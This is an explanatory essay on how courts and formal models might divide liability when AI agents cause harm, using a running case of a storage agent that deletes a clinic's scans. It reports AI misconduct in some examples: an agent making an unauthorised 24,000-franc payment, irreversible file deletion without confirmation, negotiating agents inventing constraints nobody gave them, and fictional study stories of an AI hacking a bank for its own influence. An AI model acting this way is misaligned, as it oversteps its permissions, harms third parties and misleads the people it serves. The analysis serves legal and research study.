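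The results go into a graph. Its nodes are people, companies and AI systems, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label describing the influence and a weight of light, moderate or heavy. In the example, the developer and the user each have an arrow to CreatorBot, which has an arrow to the ScraperBots. Mukherjee and Chang suppose that the developer chose the risky reward, ignored test results showing that the system preferred to infringe, and installed weak safeguards, so the developer's arrow is heavy.

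The user's share of responsibility depends on the request. A naive user who asks for a report on renewable energy bears little, especially if the system never disclosed its sub-agents. Responsibility is much greater for a sophisticated user who tells CreatorBot to get around the access restrictions on a competitor's research site. That request might break the chain of causation between the developer and the infringement, though the developer could still share liability for making a tool that was so easy to abuse. CreatorBot's role in creating the ScraperBots connects the humans' actions to the harm but does not put CreatorBot itself at fault.

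In the storage case, the graph would need another node for the storage company, which granted the delete rights and kept no backup. The company's arrow might well have the most weight. The engineer's arrow would have little weight unless he knew that some folders belonged to customers. The weight of the developer's arrow would depend on facts the clinic could learn only from the developer, such as whether the developer's tests had shown agents deleting unfamiliar files.

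The graph is a good way to make sure nobody is overlooked, but it does not calculate the weights. Mukherjee and Chang call a weight a qualitative judgement and leave it to the judge or jury. They suggest that one internal email about a risk might justify a moderate weight, and a pattern of ignored warnings a heavy one. Two experts could therefore draw the same graph and disagree about who should pay. The weight is also meant to show how much a link contributed to the harm, but the three tests mostly measure fault. A reckless developer could get a heavier weight than a careful one whose choices contributed much more to the harm.

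The foresight test also seems too easy to meet. Mukherjee and Chang count what a model has learned from its training data as possible evidence of what its developer should have known. Training data drawn from much of the internet describes almost every kind of accident, including lost medical records, so nearly any harm would count as foreseeable. Relying on the system's own warnings can make the test too hard to meet, because there is less evidence against a developer whose agent never logs a warning.

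### Less control or more responsibility

Two other proposals from 2026 start from the law on human helpers but reach nearly opposite conclusions about the person who gives an agent a vague task.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, classifies harmful steps by who planned them. If a person controls each step, the AI system is a pure tool and ordinary product law applies. In collaboration, one side sets the goal and the other works out how to reach it. In autonomous drift, the system replaces the person's goal with one of its own. The categories apply to particular steps, so a single incident can move between them.

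To classify a step, a court would check the interaction log for whether a person had set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the step was within the permissions granted. It would also check whether the step was high-risk, for example because it was irreversible or affected outsiders, and whether anyone had confirmed it.

In Yao's clearest case of collaboration, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He hadn't authorised the payment, but it was a way of getting him into Davos, so the agent had not drifted. Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. A client who chooses only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods.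 Yao would therefore place liability mainly on the developer or deployer that let the agent make such commitments without a spending limit or confirmation, unless the user had knowingly given the agent that power.

Drift resembles what lawyers call a frolic, in which an employee abandons the job to pursue their own purposes and the employer is no longer liable. If an AI agent goes on a frolic, Yao would release the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective product.

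The storage agent did not drift from its task, since freeing up storage is an obvious way to cut a bill and deleting files is an obvious way to free up storage. But deleting files without a backup is irreversible, and here it affected a third party, so Yao would expect the agent to describe the deletion and get confirmation first. If it didn't, the engineer would probably not be liable, but the developer might be. The company's liability would depend on the powers it gave the agent. A user who knowingly switches to an autonomous mode could bear more of the fault, but Yao would still require developers to build checks into the most dangerous actions.

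A client who hires a human contractor can fairly escape liability because the victim can sue the contractor, who runs a separate business and can insure it. This reasoning doesn't carry over to an AI agent, which has no such business. Yao puts the developer in the contractor's place, but the developer didn't agree to do the job and may know nothing about the client. Treating users as clients could also reward vague instructions, because a user who says less about methods looks more like a client. Yao's limits on blanket permissions reduce this problem but don't remove it.

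The method also depends heavily on logs. Yao recognises that the firm most likely to be liable often controls them, and proposes that courts draw conclusions against a firm whose records are missing or selective. Yao also expects chains of delegation to complicate the evidence. For example, the engineer's conversation with the parent agent might contain a sensible plan, while the dangerous step appears only in a message between two agents.

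Gervais and Nay start from the same law of agency but reach the opposite conclusion, that a principal who delegates discretion accepts the risk of how the agent uses it. They suggest treating an agent's system prompt, the standing instructions its deployer gives it, as the counterpart of an employee's job description. The broader the instructions, the more of the agent's conduct falls within the scope of the job, and the more the deployer is responsible for. On this view, the instruction "cut the bill by a third" would increase the storage company's responsibility because it left nearly everything to the agent.

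Gervais and Nay support this with two experiments on how agents use discretion. In fifty trials where one obstacle after another blocked a task, the agents sometimes gave up but never changed their goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over software licences, agents invented budget limits and other constraints that nobody had given them. Gervais and Nay argue that a firm that deploys such agents cannot credibly treat such behaviour as a freak accident.

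Under their proposal, a court could attribute an agent's act to a company for one purpose, such as negligence, without giving the agent rights or treating the act as a crime. They would decide when an agent's conduct should count as intentional by considering how independently it acted, how persistently it pursued its goal, whether its design led people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and how risky the setting was. They reject legal personhood for AI systems because it could let people shift blame onto something a court cannot meaningfully punish. An agent with no assets also could not compensate the clinic.

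Holding principals vicariously liable for their AI agents would close the gap that the instrument rule leaves between human and AI helpers. But vicarious liability normally requires an employee who committed a wrong, and an agent without legal duties cannot commit one. A court would have to imagine what a careful person would have done in the agent's place, which would be a new rule. English courts would find this harder, given the taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system.

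The proposal also does not specify which principal should pay when there are several. An employee usually has one employer, but the storage agent has a deployer that gave it instructions and a developer that trained it. Gervais and Nay say that responsibility should follow what each party controlled, but they give no way to weigh training against instructions. Calling the deletion intentional could also hurt the clinic, because liability insurance often excludes intentional harm. If the storage company is short of money, the clinic may be better off if the court calls the deletion careless.

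Gervais and Nay's rule seems the better starting point for a company that uses an agent on other people's files. The storage company chose the task, granted the permissions and took the clinic's money. Yao's rule suits a private user like the man in the Davos case, who had little ability to judge what the agent might do and was himself the victim. A company that compensates the clinic can still try to recover the money from the developer if the agent lacked a basic check.

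### Who would pay in the storage case

The table shows the most likely results under current law. It assumes that the contract requires the storage company to keep the scans, that the developer released the agent in the EU after the Directive began to apply, and that a patient was injured because a scan was missing. The clinic might recover less than its full loss if it was careless not to keep its own copies. In the published script variant, much depends on whether the stranger is an outside contractor or the second clinic's employee. The second clinic can sue a contractor, but it may have to bear the loss itself if the stranger is its employee.

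| Variant | United States | England | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Buggy script | **Clinic:** paid by the storage company under the contract. **Patient:** paid by the storage company if its staff were careless, or by the developer if the agent counts as a defective product. | **Clinic:** paid by the storage company under the contract. **Patient:** paid by the storage company if its staff were careless, or possibly by the clinic under a non-delegable duty. | **Clinic:** paid by the storage company under national contract law. **Patient:** paid by the developer if the agent was defective, or possibly by the storage company as the script's manufacturer. |
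| (b) Sub-agent | Same as (a). In California, neither firm can use the sub-agent's autonomy as a defence. | Same as (a), with a stronger negligence claim against the developer if it could have foreseen this kind of deletion. | **Clinic:** same as (a). **Patient:** paid by the developer if the agent was defective, or by the storage company if careless under national law. |
| (c) Published script | **Second clinic and patient:** paid by the stranger or his firm if he was careless, and possibly by the storage company if it was careless to let the agent publish the script. | Same as in the United States. The patient might also claim from the second clinic under a non-delegable duty. | Same under national law. The Directive probably exempts the script, but the patient could claim from the developer if the agent was defective. |
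| (d) Trained model | **Clinic:** same as (a). **Patient:** paid by the storage company if it was careless not to test the model. A claim against the developer is weaker than in (a). | **Clinic:** same as (a). **Patient:** paid by the storage company if it was careless not to test the model, or possibly by the clinic. | **Clinic:** same as (a). **Patient:** possibly paid by the storage company as the model's manufacturer, or by the developer if the parent agent was defective. |

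## Dividing responsibility among contributors

A patient or clinic can often claim against several parties at once, and someone then has to decide how much each party should pay. Mukherjee and Chang's graph leaves that decision to a court's judgement. Computer scientists have tried to calculate the shares using structural causal models and a rule that game theorists use to divide profits. The calculation is easy, but the result depends on how one counts the contributors, and an AI system that starts nine sub-agents could count as one contributor or ten.

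### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern observe in *Responsibility and Blame* that if a candidate wins an election 11–0, every voter helped to cause the victory, but each seems less responsible for it than if the result had been 6–5. They define an act's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other acts that would have to change before this one decided the outcome. In the 6–5 election, each of the winner's voters was already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides first, so the degree is 1/6. An act that did not cause the outcome has degree 0.

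Suppose the storage company requires two approvals for any large deletion. The parent asks three sub-agents, and all three approve deleting the scans. No single approval was decisive, because the other two would have been enough. But if one had refused, both remaining approvals would have been necessary. So k is 1, and each sub-agent's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The three degrees add up to 3/2.

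Degrees of responsibility therefore measure how close an act came to being decisive, not its share of a total. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

The degree of responsibility assumes that we know all the facts, while the *degree of blame* depends on what someone believed before acting. It is the average of the degrees of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have degree of blame 1/10.

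Suppose an engineer replaces one of the three sub-agents in the approvals example. He approves the deletion without seeing the other two votes, and thinks each remaining sub-agent has an independent 90% chance of approving. By his estimate, there is an 81% chance that both approve, which would make his degree of responsibility 1/2, and an 18% chance that exactly one does, which would make it 1. If neither does, the deletion doesn't happen. His degree of blame is therefore 0.81 × 1/2 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.585.

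That calculation assumes he knew the deletion would destroy something valuable. If he thought the folder held rubbish, his degree of blame for losing medical records is 0 based on his own beliefs, but much higher based on the beliefs he would have had if he had opened a file. Chockler and Halpern allow either, and note that a lawyer would argue for the beliefs the person *should* have had. The formula doesn't determine which beliefs to use, and it also leaves out the person's intentions and the alternatives they had, both of which matter for moral blame.

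### Shares that add up

A court dividing damages needs shares that add up to one, and the Shapley value from game theory provides them. A contributor's share is the difference it makes when it joins those before it, averaged over every possible order of joining. If three sub-agents each approve an action that needs only two approvals, the second approval is always the one that allows the action. Each sub-agent comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a share of 1/3.

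*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) justifies using the Shapley value to divide blame by setting three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group. Renaming the contributors must not change anyone's share. A contributor who adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one case as in another must also get at least as large a share in the first case. An earlier theorem shows that only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions.

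The contributors' shares need not add up to the whole harm, because some of the risk may have been unavoidable. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Even with braking, the first car would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second a 60% chance. So the chance of a crash was 100% if neither braked, 60% if only the second did, 20% if only the first did, and 12% if both did. The Shapley value gives the first car 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first car's braking would have reduced the risk more. The shares add up to 0.88 because neither car is held responsible for the 12% risk that would have remained if both had braked.

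The same figures would apply if the storage company could have run a check that catches 80% of wrong deletions, the developer could have built in an independent one that catches 40%, and neither did. The company would get the larger share, even though each left out one check.

### How splitting a system changes the shares

Suppose a deletion goes ahead only if a person and an AI system both approve it. Each gets a Shapley share of 1/2. Now suppose the developer splits the AI system into two parts, one that selects files and one that checks the selection. The deletion needs both parts and the person, so each of the three gets 1/3. The person's share has fallen from 1/2, although the person did exactly the same thing. If the AI system had ten necessary parts, the person's share would be 1/11.

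*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) studies this problem in a setting where data providers are paid for their contributions and one provider can register under several names. If n contributors are all necessary and one splits into k necessary parts, its total share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). The paper proves that no rule can both keep exact Shapley fairness between the registered names and ensure that providers never gain by splitting.

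Splitting can also reduce a contributor's share. In an example from *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014), one of two necessary players splits into five parts, any one of which is enough. The other player now tips the outcome unless they come first in the order, so their share rises to 5/6, leaving 1/6 for the five parts combined. A developer could therefore reduce its system's share of blame by having five interchangeable sub-agents approve each deletion when one approval is enough.

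The Owen value corrects for both effects by treating the parts as one group and counting only the orders in which members of a group arrive together. If a person and two AI parts are all necessary for the harm, there are four such orders, and the harm occurs only once the last of the three arrives. The person is last in two orders and each part is last in one, so the person's share is 1/2 and each part's share is 1/4.

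| Approvals needed (all given) | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and one AI | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Person and both of two AI parts | 1 each | 1/3 each | Person 1/2, parts 1/4 each |
| Person and any one of five AI parts | Person 1, parts 1/5 each | Person 5/6, parts 1/30 each | Person 1/2, parts 1/10 each |

The person's degree of responsibility doesn't change either, since the deletion could never have happened without the person's approval.

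### When a parent and its products count as one group

To use the Owen value, someone must first decide which contributors to group together, and the parties have reasons to disagree about the grouping. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) notes that "breaking off pays" when necessary players share a prize, because parts that count separately collect more in total. The incentive is reversed when they share blame, so whoever answers for the AI system will want its necessary parts to count as one, while the person will want them to count separately.

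Guillermo Owen introduced the method in 1977, in *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*, for players who are "more likely to act together than others". A parent and its sub-agents usually fit that description, since the parent starts them, writes their instructions and collects their reports. A useful test is whether the number of parts could change while everything else that matters stayed the same. If the parent could have done the whole job in one session but instead started two sub-agents with the same model and permissions, that choice should not affect how much the engineer owes.

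By this test, the agent and its buggy script are one contributor, and so are the parent and its sub-agent. The trained model counts as part of the agent that made it, but the company that kept running it for months is a separate contributor. The stranger who ran the published script is also separate, because he chose to run it without direction from anyone at the company. A sub-agent that another firm built and runs is a harder case. It acts on the parent's instructions, but the other firm chose its training and safeguards, so treating it as part of the parent would hide that firm's contribution.

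The Owen value also requires every player to belong to exactly one group, as *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) explains. In real systems, groups overlap. The storage agent runs on the developer's model with the company's permissions, so it could belong with either.

It would be simpler to divide damages only among the people and firms who can pay, and leave out the AI systems. The number of sub-agents would then make no difference. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to a precedent in company law, which treats a firm as a single legal entity and usually holds it liable instead of its individual employees. The comparison works well when one firm runs all the agents, but less well for a chain of agents from three companies, which has no common owner or assets.

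A developer trying to repair a system, by contrast, needs to know which part failed, so the parts should count separately, but the calculation can become enormous. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that an exact Shapley value requires evaluating the system with many different subsets of agents. Twenty sub-agents have more than a million subsets, and replaying each one a hundred times would take over a hundred million runs. Combining the sub-agents into four groups would reduce the number of subsets to sixteen.

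### Blame for failing to coordinate

A group can sometimes easily prevent a harm that no member could prevent alone. In an example from Friedenberg and Halpern, 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects ten others to overfish, so he does too. Because his choice makes almost no difference to the outcome, he bears almost no individual blame for the loss of the fish.

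Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the blame of the group. They compare the chance of the harm as things stood with the chance under some arrangement that the group could have made, such as fines for overfishing. Then they reduce the blame according to what that arrangement would have cost:

group blame = fall in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

N, a number larger than any of the costs involved, sets how much cost reduces blame. Suppose an agreement would have cut the chance of losing the fish from 90% to 10%, a drop of 0.8. If it would have cost $2,000 and N is $10,000, the group's blame is that drop times the fraction of N left after subtracting the cost, or 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the fishermen spoke different languages and agreeing would have cost $9,000, the blame falls to 0.08. The group's blame is the highest figure that any feasible arrangement gives, and the Shapley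 value divides it among the members.

They illustrate the division with a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no, and the bill fails. One of them thought that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes, that members could raise those chances by lobbying, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000 units. The group's blame is about 0.39 and hers is about 0.07. If she had thought changing her vote would cost only 500 units, her blame would rise to 0.12. A member who held the same beliefs, including the 2,000-unit cost, but voted yes still gets 0.02 because she could have lobbied the others.

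If lobbying is less effective, the group's blame falls to about 0.32, since it could have done less to pass the bill. But the first member's blame rises slightly, to 0.08, because her own vote matters more when persuasion is weak.

The storage company could fail in the same way as the fishermen. Suppose its engineers and its customer records team each know that some folders belong to clinics, and each assumes that the other has told the agent. One message between them would have prevented the loss, so the group's blame is high even if neither team thought it could change the outcome alone. Strangers who download a published script could not coordinate so easily. However, the formula doesn't fix the value of N, and a company would prefer a value that makes its costs look like a good excuse.

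### Decisions made in sequence

Agents usually make many decisions in a row, which causes problems for all these measures. Suppose a sub-agent deletes the scans on Monday, and would otherwise have deleted them on Tuesday. Saving the scans would require changing what it does on both days, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. A sub-agent that would have tried only once has degree 1, so persistence appears to reduce responsibility.

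*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes this problem using an assassin who would have poisoned the victim's water later if he had not done so earlier. The paper leaves an agent's own backup acts out of the count, which restores the degree to 1. But if a second sub-agent would have made Tuesday's deletion, the first one's degree remains 1/2, unless we treat both as one agent because they have the same parent.

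Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) had already demonstrated a different weakness of the Shapley value in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. In their simulation, two agents controlled one figure on a grid. The second agent could override the first but incurred a penalty for doing so, and it used a model of the first agent's behaviour to decide when to override. It performed best when that model was accurate, but its Shapley share of the blame was lower under some inaccurate models. An agent that learned to minimise its blame would therefore perform worse.

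"On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making" proves that no method can guarantee that an agent's blame never rises when its behavior improves, while also dividing all the blame, treating equal contributors equally and giving no blame to agents who make no difference. It proposes a method called average participation, which leaves some blame unassigned. For every possible group of agents, the method calculates how much better the group could have done and divides that amount equally among the members who make a difference. It then averages each agent's share over all the groups. If there are two agents and only a change by both could have prevented a loss, each gets 1/6 of the blame and the other two-thirds is unassigned. Even this method satisfies only a weaker version of the condition that improving never increases an agent's blame.

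The 2021 paper also proposes that uncertainty about what agents did should never increase anyone's blame. It calls this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In simulations where agents' behaviour was estimated from imperfect information, using the best estimate tended to blame agents too much. This protection is sensible for a person who had no control over the records, but it would reward a firm that chose not to log its agents' messages. Yao's proposal to draw conclusions against such a firm seems better.

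Another approach measures how much of an action's effect came through later decision-makers. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou et al., 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment fails, but it would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at one step. About 54% of that improvement would have come through changes in the patient's condition, and the rest through the clinician's and the AI's later actions. If the clinician could not have predicted the AI's actions, Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest leaving out the part of the effect that would have come through them, which gives the clinician 73.5% of the blame for the decision.

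An engineer could make a similar argument about a sub-agent's choices. The argument would be strong if nobody could have expected what the sub-agent did, but weak if the sub-agent deleted a folder after the engineer had told the parent agent to save money on storage.

The method can also give a parent no credit for a result it influenced. In another of their experiments, a language model instructed two simulated workers that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one worker pick up a different object, the model responded by sending that worker to a different destination. The model received no credit for the changed result because it could affect the world only through the workers. A parent that only writes instructions could also receive no credit, however bad the instructions were.

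### How the law divides damages

Suppose the lost scans cost the clinic $1 million, and a court finds the storage company 60% at fault, the developer 30%, and an outside consultant who set the agent's permissions 10%. Under *joint and several liability*, the clinic can collect the full $1 million from any one of them. If the developer pays it all, it can bring *contribution claims* to recover $600,000 from the storage company and $100,000 from the consultant. Under *proportionate fault*, each owes the clinic only its own share.

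The difference matters most when a contributor cannot pay. If the storage company is bankrupt, joint and several liability makes the developer and the consultant cover its $600,000, which is hard on a developer that was only 30% at fault. Proportionate fault leaves that loss with the clinic, which was not at fault at all.

Joint and several liability also does not track degrees of responsibility well. Chockler and Halpern imagine two children whose rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, when either rock would have broken it. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if one can't pay, the owner can recover the full $100 from the other. Friedenberg and Halpern think this shows that courts consider more than blame when they decide what a victim can collect. Degrees of blame are more likely to matter afterwards, in contribution claims between the defendants.

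The Shapley value is a plausible guide at that stage. Friedenberg and Halpern report that Ferey and Dehez (2016) applied it to cases where the damage one person does depends on what others did earlier, and found that the results matched some existing case law. For example, suppose the agent's script does $600,000 of damage, and a careless technician, who would have done none without the script, does another $400,000 while trying to recover the files. The Shapley value assigns $800,000 to whoever answers for the script and $200,000 to the technician. The additional $400,000 is split equally because both the script and the technician were necessary for it.

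A court could also use shares to reflect doubt about causation. In another example from Chockler and Halpern, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. If the neighbour catches one, there is a one-in-three chance that the insecticide made the difference, which suggests damages of $100. In the replay example, there is a 25% chance that the vague wording made the difference, so the same reasoning would make whoever was responsible for the wording liable for a quarter of the clinic's loss. A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would award nothing in either case, because both chances are below 50%.

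All these methods need evidence of who did what. Srinivasan, in a 2026 article on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, describes a chain in which one company's agent hands work to a second company's agent, which calls a third's. Without a record of each hand-off, a court has no basis for dividing fault. Srinivasan suggests that legislators require logs and choose among joint and several liability, proportionate fault, and a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise.

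Adding sub-agents doesn't dilute the presumption. It would also give that developer a reason to keep good logs, since it would need them to shift the blame. But in the storage case, the presumption would initially hold the developer responsible even though the company granted the delete rights and kept no backup. Joint and several liability seems better for the clinic, which could collect from whichever firm had money and leave the firms to argue about the logs.

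### Whether blame is a fixed quantity

Blame may have no fixed total, unlike damages, which must add up to the victim's loss. Zimmerman's view that two people can each be fully to blame for one death conflicts with the condition that individual shares must sum to the group's total. It also conflicts with reading Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility as moral blame, because two gunmen who each fired a fatal shot would get only 1/2 each.

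The philosopher D. E. Cooper objected to the same condition in 1968 for a different reason. As Friedenberg and Halpern recount, he compared a group's responsibility to the taste of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a specific amount of flavour in each. If he is right, the storage company could be to blame for a badly organised approval system even if its staff do not have individual shares that add up to the company's blame.

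Treating blame as a fixed quantity would also make it too easy to reduce. Suppose a manager approves the deletion without looking at the files. If 20 colleagues do the same and any one approval is enough, the manager's Shapley share and degree of responsibility both fall from 1 to 1/21, even though the manager was just as careless. The colleagues' carelessness is a good reason to divide the compensation, but it doesn't make the manager less blameworthy.

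## How people judge harm done through an intermediary

A formula that assigns a manager less blame because 20 colleagues were equally careless seems mistaken, but ordinary people may make a similar mistake. Their judgements matter in court because American juries usually decide whether a defendant's act was the proximate cause of a harm. They also matter to legal theory because Hart and Honoré presented their rule about free, deliberate and informed acts as a common-sense principle that judges had borrowed, and psychologists can test whether people use any such principle.

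In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five studies on causal chains that include an AI system. They recruited people in Britain and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and gave each a short fictional story. In the story, an AI system used by millions of people hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank, and investigators trace the attack to a conversation with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the losses, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen them. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. The ratings did not have to add up to 100.

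### Who chose to hack the bank

In the first study, 50 people read that Henry asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to do this by hacking a bank. On average, they rated the AI 80.4 and Henry 42.2 for causing the losses. For blame, the averages were 78.4 and 45.0. Participants may have rated the AI higher because it acted last, because it did something illegal when Henry's request was innocent, or because it meant to hack the bank and he did not. Of the explanations participants gave for their ratings, 26% mentioned intention or foresight, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

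The second study gave about 160 other people one of three versions. In one, Henry told the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank's accounts. The AI still did the hacking and acted last, but Henry was rated higher as a cause, by 82.0 to 62.2, and blamed far more, by 86.7 to 47.4. So acting last is not enough for people to see an AI as the main cause. In the version that repeated the vague request, the AI got the higher rating, by 79.5 to 50.9.

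In the remaining version, the AI also chose the goal. Henry mentioned that he wanted money for a political campaign, and the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence. The ratings hardly changed, at 78.1 for the AI and 48.0 for Henry. Henry's rating is high for someone who had only talked about his plans. Participants put the likelihood of the hack without him at only about 48 out of 100, so many of them may have been rating whether he triggered it, which is closer to the but-for test than to a judgment about who should answer for the loss.

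An engineer who tells an agent to cut a bill by a third is like the Henry who made a vague request, while one who tells it to empty a particular folder is more like the Henry who ordered the hack. The comparison is rough because the AI in these stories deliberately commits a crime, and people may judge an accidental deletion differently.

In their third study, with 160 participants, Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry hacked the bank. When the AI explicitly told him to break into the accounts, participants rated Henry 84.4 as a cause and the AI 56.3. Participants had also rated Henry higher than the AI when he gave that order and the AI carried it out. When the AI told him only to make money quickly, and hacking was his own idea, they rated him 92.7, compared with 79.5 for an AI that made the same choice. They rated the AI 27.4 for giving the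 vague instruction, compared with 50.9 for Henry when he gave it.

The same conduct therefore affects people's judgments more when a person does it than when an AI does. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a person can refuse an order but an AI must follow it. This explains the stories with an explicit order well, but it is less convincing for the vague request, where the AI had plainly made its own decision. The reversed stories are also rather strange, since the AI wants the money for its own political campaign, which some readers may not have taken seriously.

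### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

The fourth study, with about 160 people, added the AI's developer. In the version with an explicit order, the developer had discovered in testing that the AI could identify banks' systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the version with a vague request, the developer had not done adequate security tests, and Henry went grocery shopping while the AI worked.

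Participants rated the developer as a major cause in both versions. After the vague request, they blamed the developer most (82.2), followed by the AI (68.5) and Henry (36.4). After the explicit order, they rated the developer's ability to foresee the harm at 80.8 and Henry's at 71.3, even though Henry had ordered it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people assume developers know in general what their systems might do.

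The researchers also think these results count against the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI acted by itself. But the developer was at fault in both versions. Matthias worried about machines whose makers had done nothing wrong, and a story about a careful developer would have tested that concern better. Even then, people's willingness to blame the developer would not prove that the developer deserved blame.

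In the fifth study, again with 160 people, the AI had two parts. A language model planned the steps and an "agentic tool" carried them out. After an explicit order, this split made little difference to the ratings. After the vague request, Henry's causal rating was 25.0, about half the 50.9 he got when the AI was a single system. His blame rating was 28.2 instead of 49.7.

The table shows the average causal ratings from all five studies.

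| Story | Henry | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague request, AI chooses to hack (first study) | 42.2 | 80.4 | |
| Henry orders the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | |
| Vague request, AI chooses to hack (second study) | 50.9 | 79.5 | |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | |
| AI orders the hack, Henry does it | 84.4 | 56.3 | |
| AI makes a vague request, Henry chooses to hack | 27.4 for the AI's request, 92.7 for Henry's hack | | |
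| Henry orders the hack, careless developer | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Vague request, careless developer | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Henry orders the hack, AI in two parts | 88.7 | Model 51.8, tool 56.7 | |
| Vague request, AI in two parts | 25.0 | Model 68.7, tool 78.4 | |

Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI into a language model and a tool also lowered the AI's own rating, but they compare the undivided AI (79.5) with the language model alone (68.7). The tool was rated almost as high as the undivided AI.

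The fall in Henry's rating also needs care, because it comes from comparing different people who read slightly different stories. In the second study, readers learned at the end that Henry wanted to fund a political campaign. The stories with a developer or a divided AI left this out, as did the first study, where Henry's rating was 42.2. Measured from that baseline, adding the developer lowered his rating by only about 4 points, which could easily be chance. Splitting the AI still lowered it by about 17, which is much harder to explain by chance. The developer's real effect may be larger than 4 points, since leaving the AI unsupervised could have raised Henry's rating.

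After the vague request, people assigned more total blame when more parties were involved, rather than simply dividing a fixed amount. The average blame ratings for all parties added up to about 123 in the first study, 177 when the AI had two parts and 187 when there was a developer. *Causes, Enablers and the Law* reports the same pattern. These results only partly agree with Zimmerman, because Henry's blame fell when the AI had two parts, much as his Shapley share would have.

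Lawyers could exploit this. In the storage case, the defence would describe a parent agent, a sub-agent and the tool that sent the delete command to protect the engineer, while the clinic's lawyer would talk about "the company's AI". Jurors may also blame the AI's autonomy even where AB 316 bars defendants from raising it as a defence.

### People who act through other people

Some of these effects also appear when everyone in the chain is human. Lagnado and Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, found that people rated intentional actions as more causal and more blameworthy than unintentional ones or physical events. People also gave higher ratings to later events than to earlier ones, and to foreseeable actions than to unforeseeable ones.

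Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied a case closer to delegation in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*. They told 90 people in Britain about Adam, who instructs a hired attacker called Ben to attack Veronica. She dies of her injuries. When the ratings were converted into shares of 100, Ben received 58.4 of the causal responsibility and Adam 41.6. Blame was split more evenly, with 54.2 for Ben and 45.9 for Adam. People treated the hired attacker as more of a cause than the man who gave the order, whereas they treated an AI that obeyed an order as less of a cause than the person who gave it. The two crimes are different, but the contrast fits the idea that people excuse an AI for doing as it was told.

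In another version, with 99 people split between the two stories, Veronica survives with a permanently damaged leg and later dies in a fall that the injury caused. Both men's causal ratings were lower than when she died in the attack, but still averaged over 75. The extra event weakened the causal connection in these participants' judgments but did not break it, whereas a court deciding whether there was an intervening act has to answer yes or no.

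The third study by Cheung and colleagues fits poorly with Hart and Honoré's rule, under which Ben would break the causal chain only by killing Veronica deliberately. In the study, 136 people rated Adam and Ben as causes of her death, in scenarios that varied whether each man meant her to die. When Adam had only wanted her roughed up, participants rated him 80.3 and Ben 95.4. When Adam had wanted her dead, the two men's ratings did not clearly differ. Whether Ben killed her deliberately or by accident made no detectable difference to the gap between the two men, though under the rule it should matter a good deal. But many of the ratings were close to 100, which could have hidden a difference.

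A planner's intentions can also affect how people judge the person who carries out the act. Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw (2015) used stories in which a third party creates the situation that leads someone to do wrong. Participants blamed the wrongdoer less if the third party had intended that act. This suggests that people would blame an agent less if a user had deliberately manipulated it, but perhaps not if an engineer had merely given it a careless instruction.

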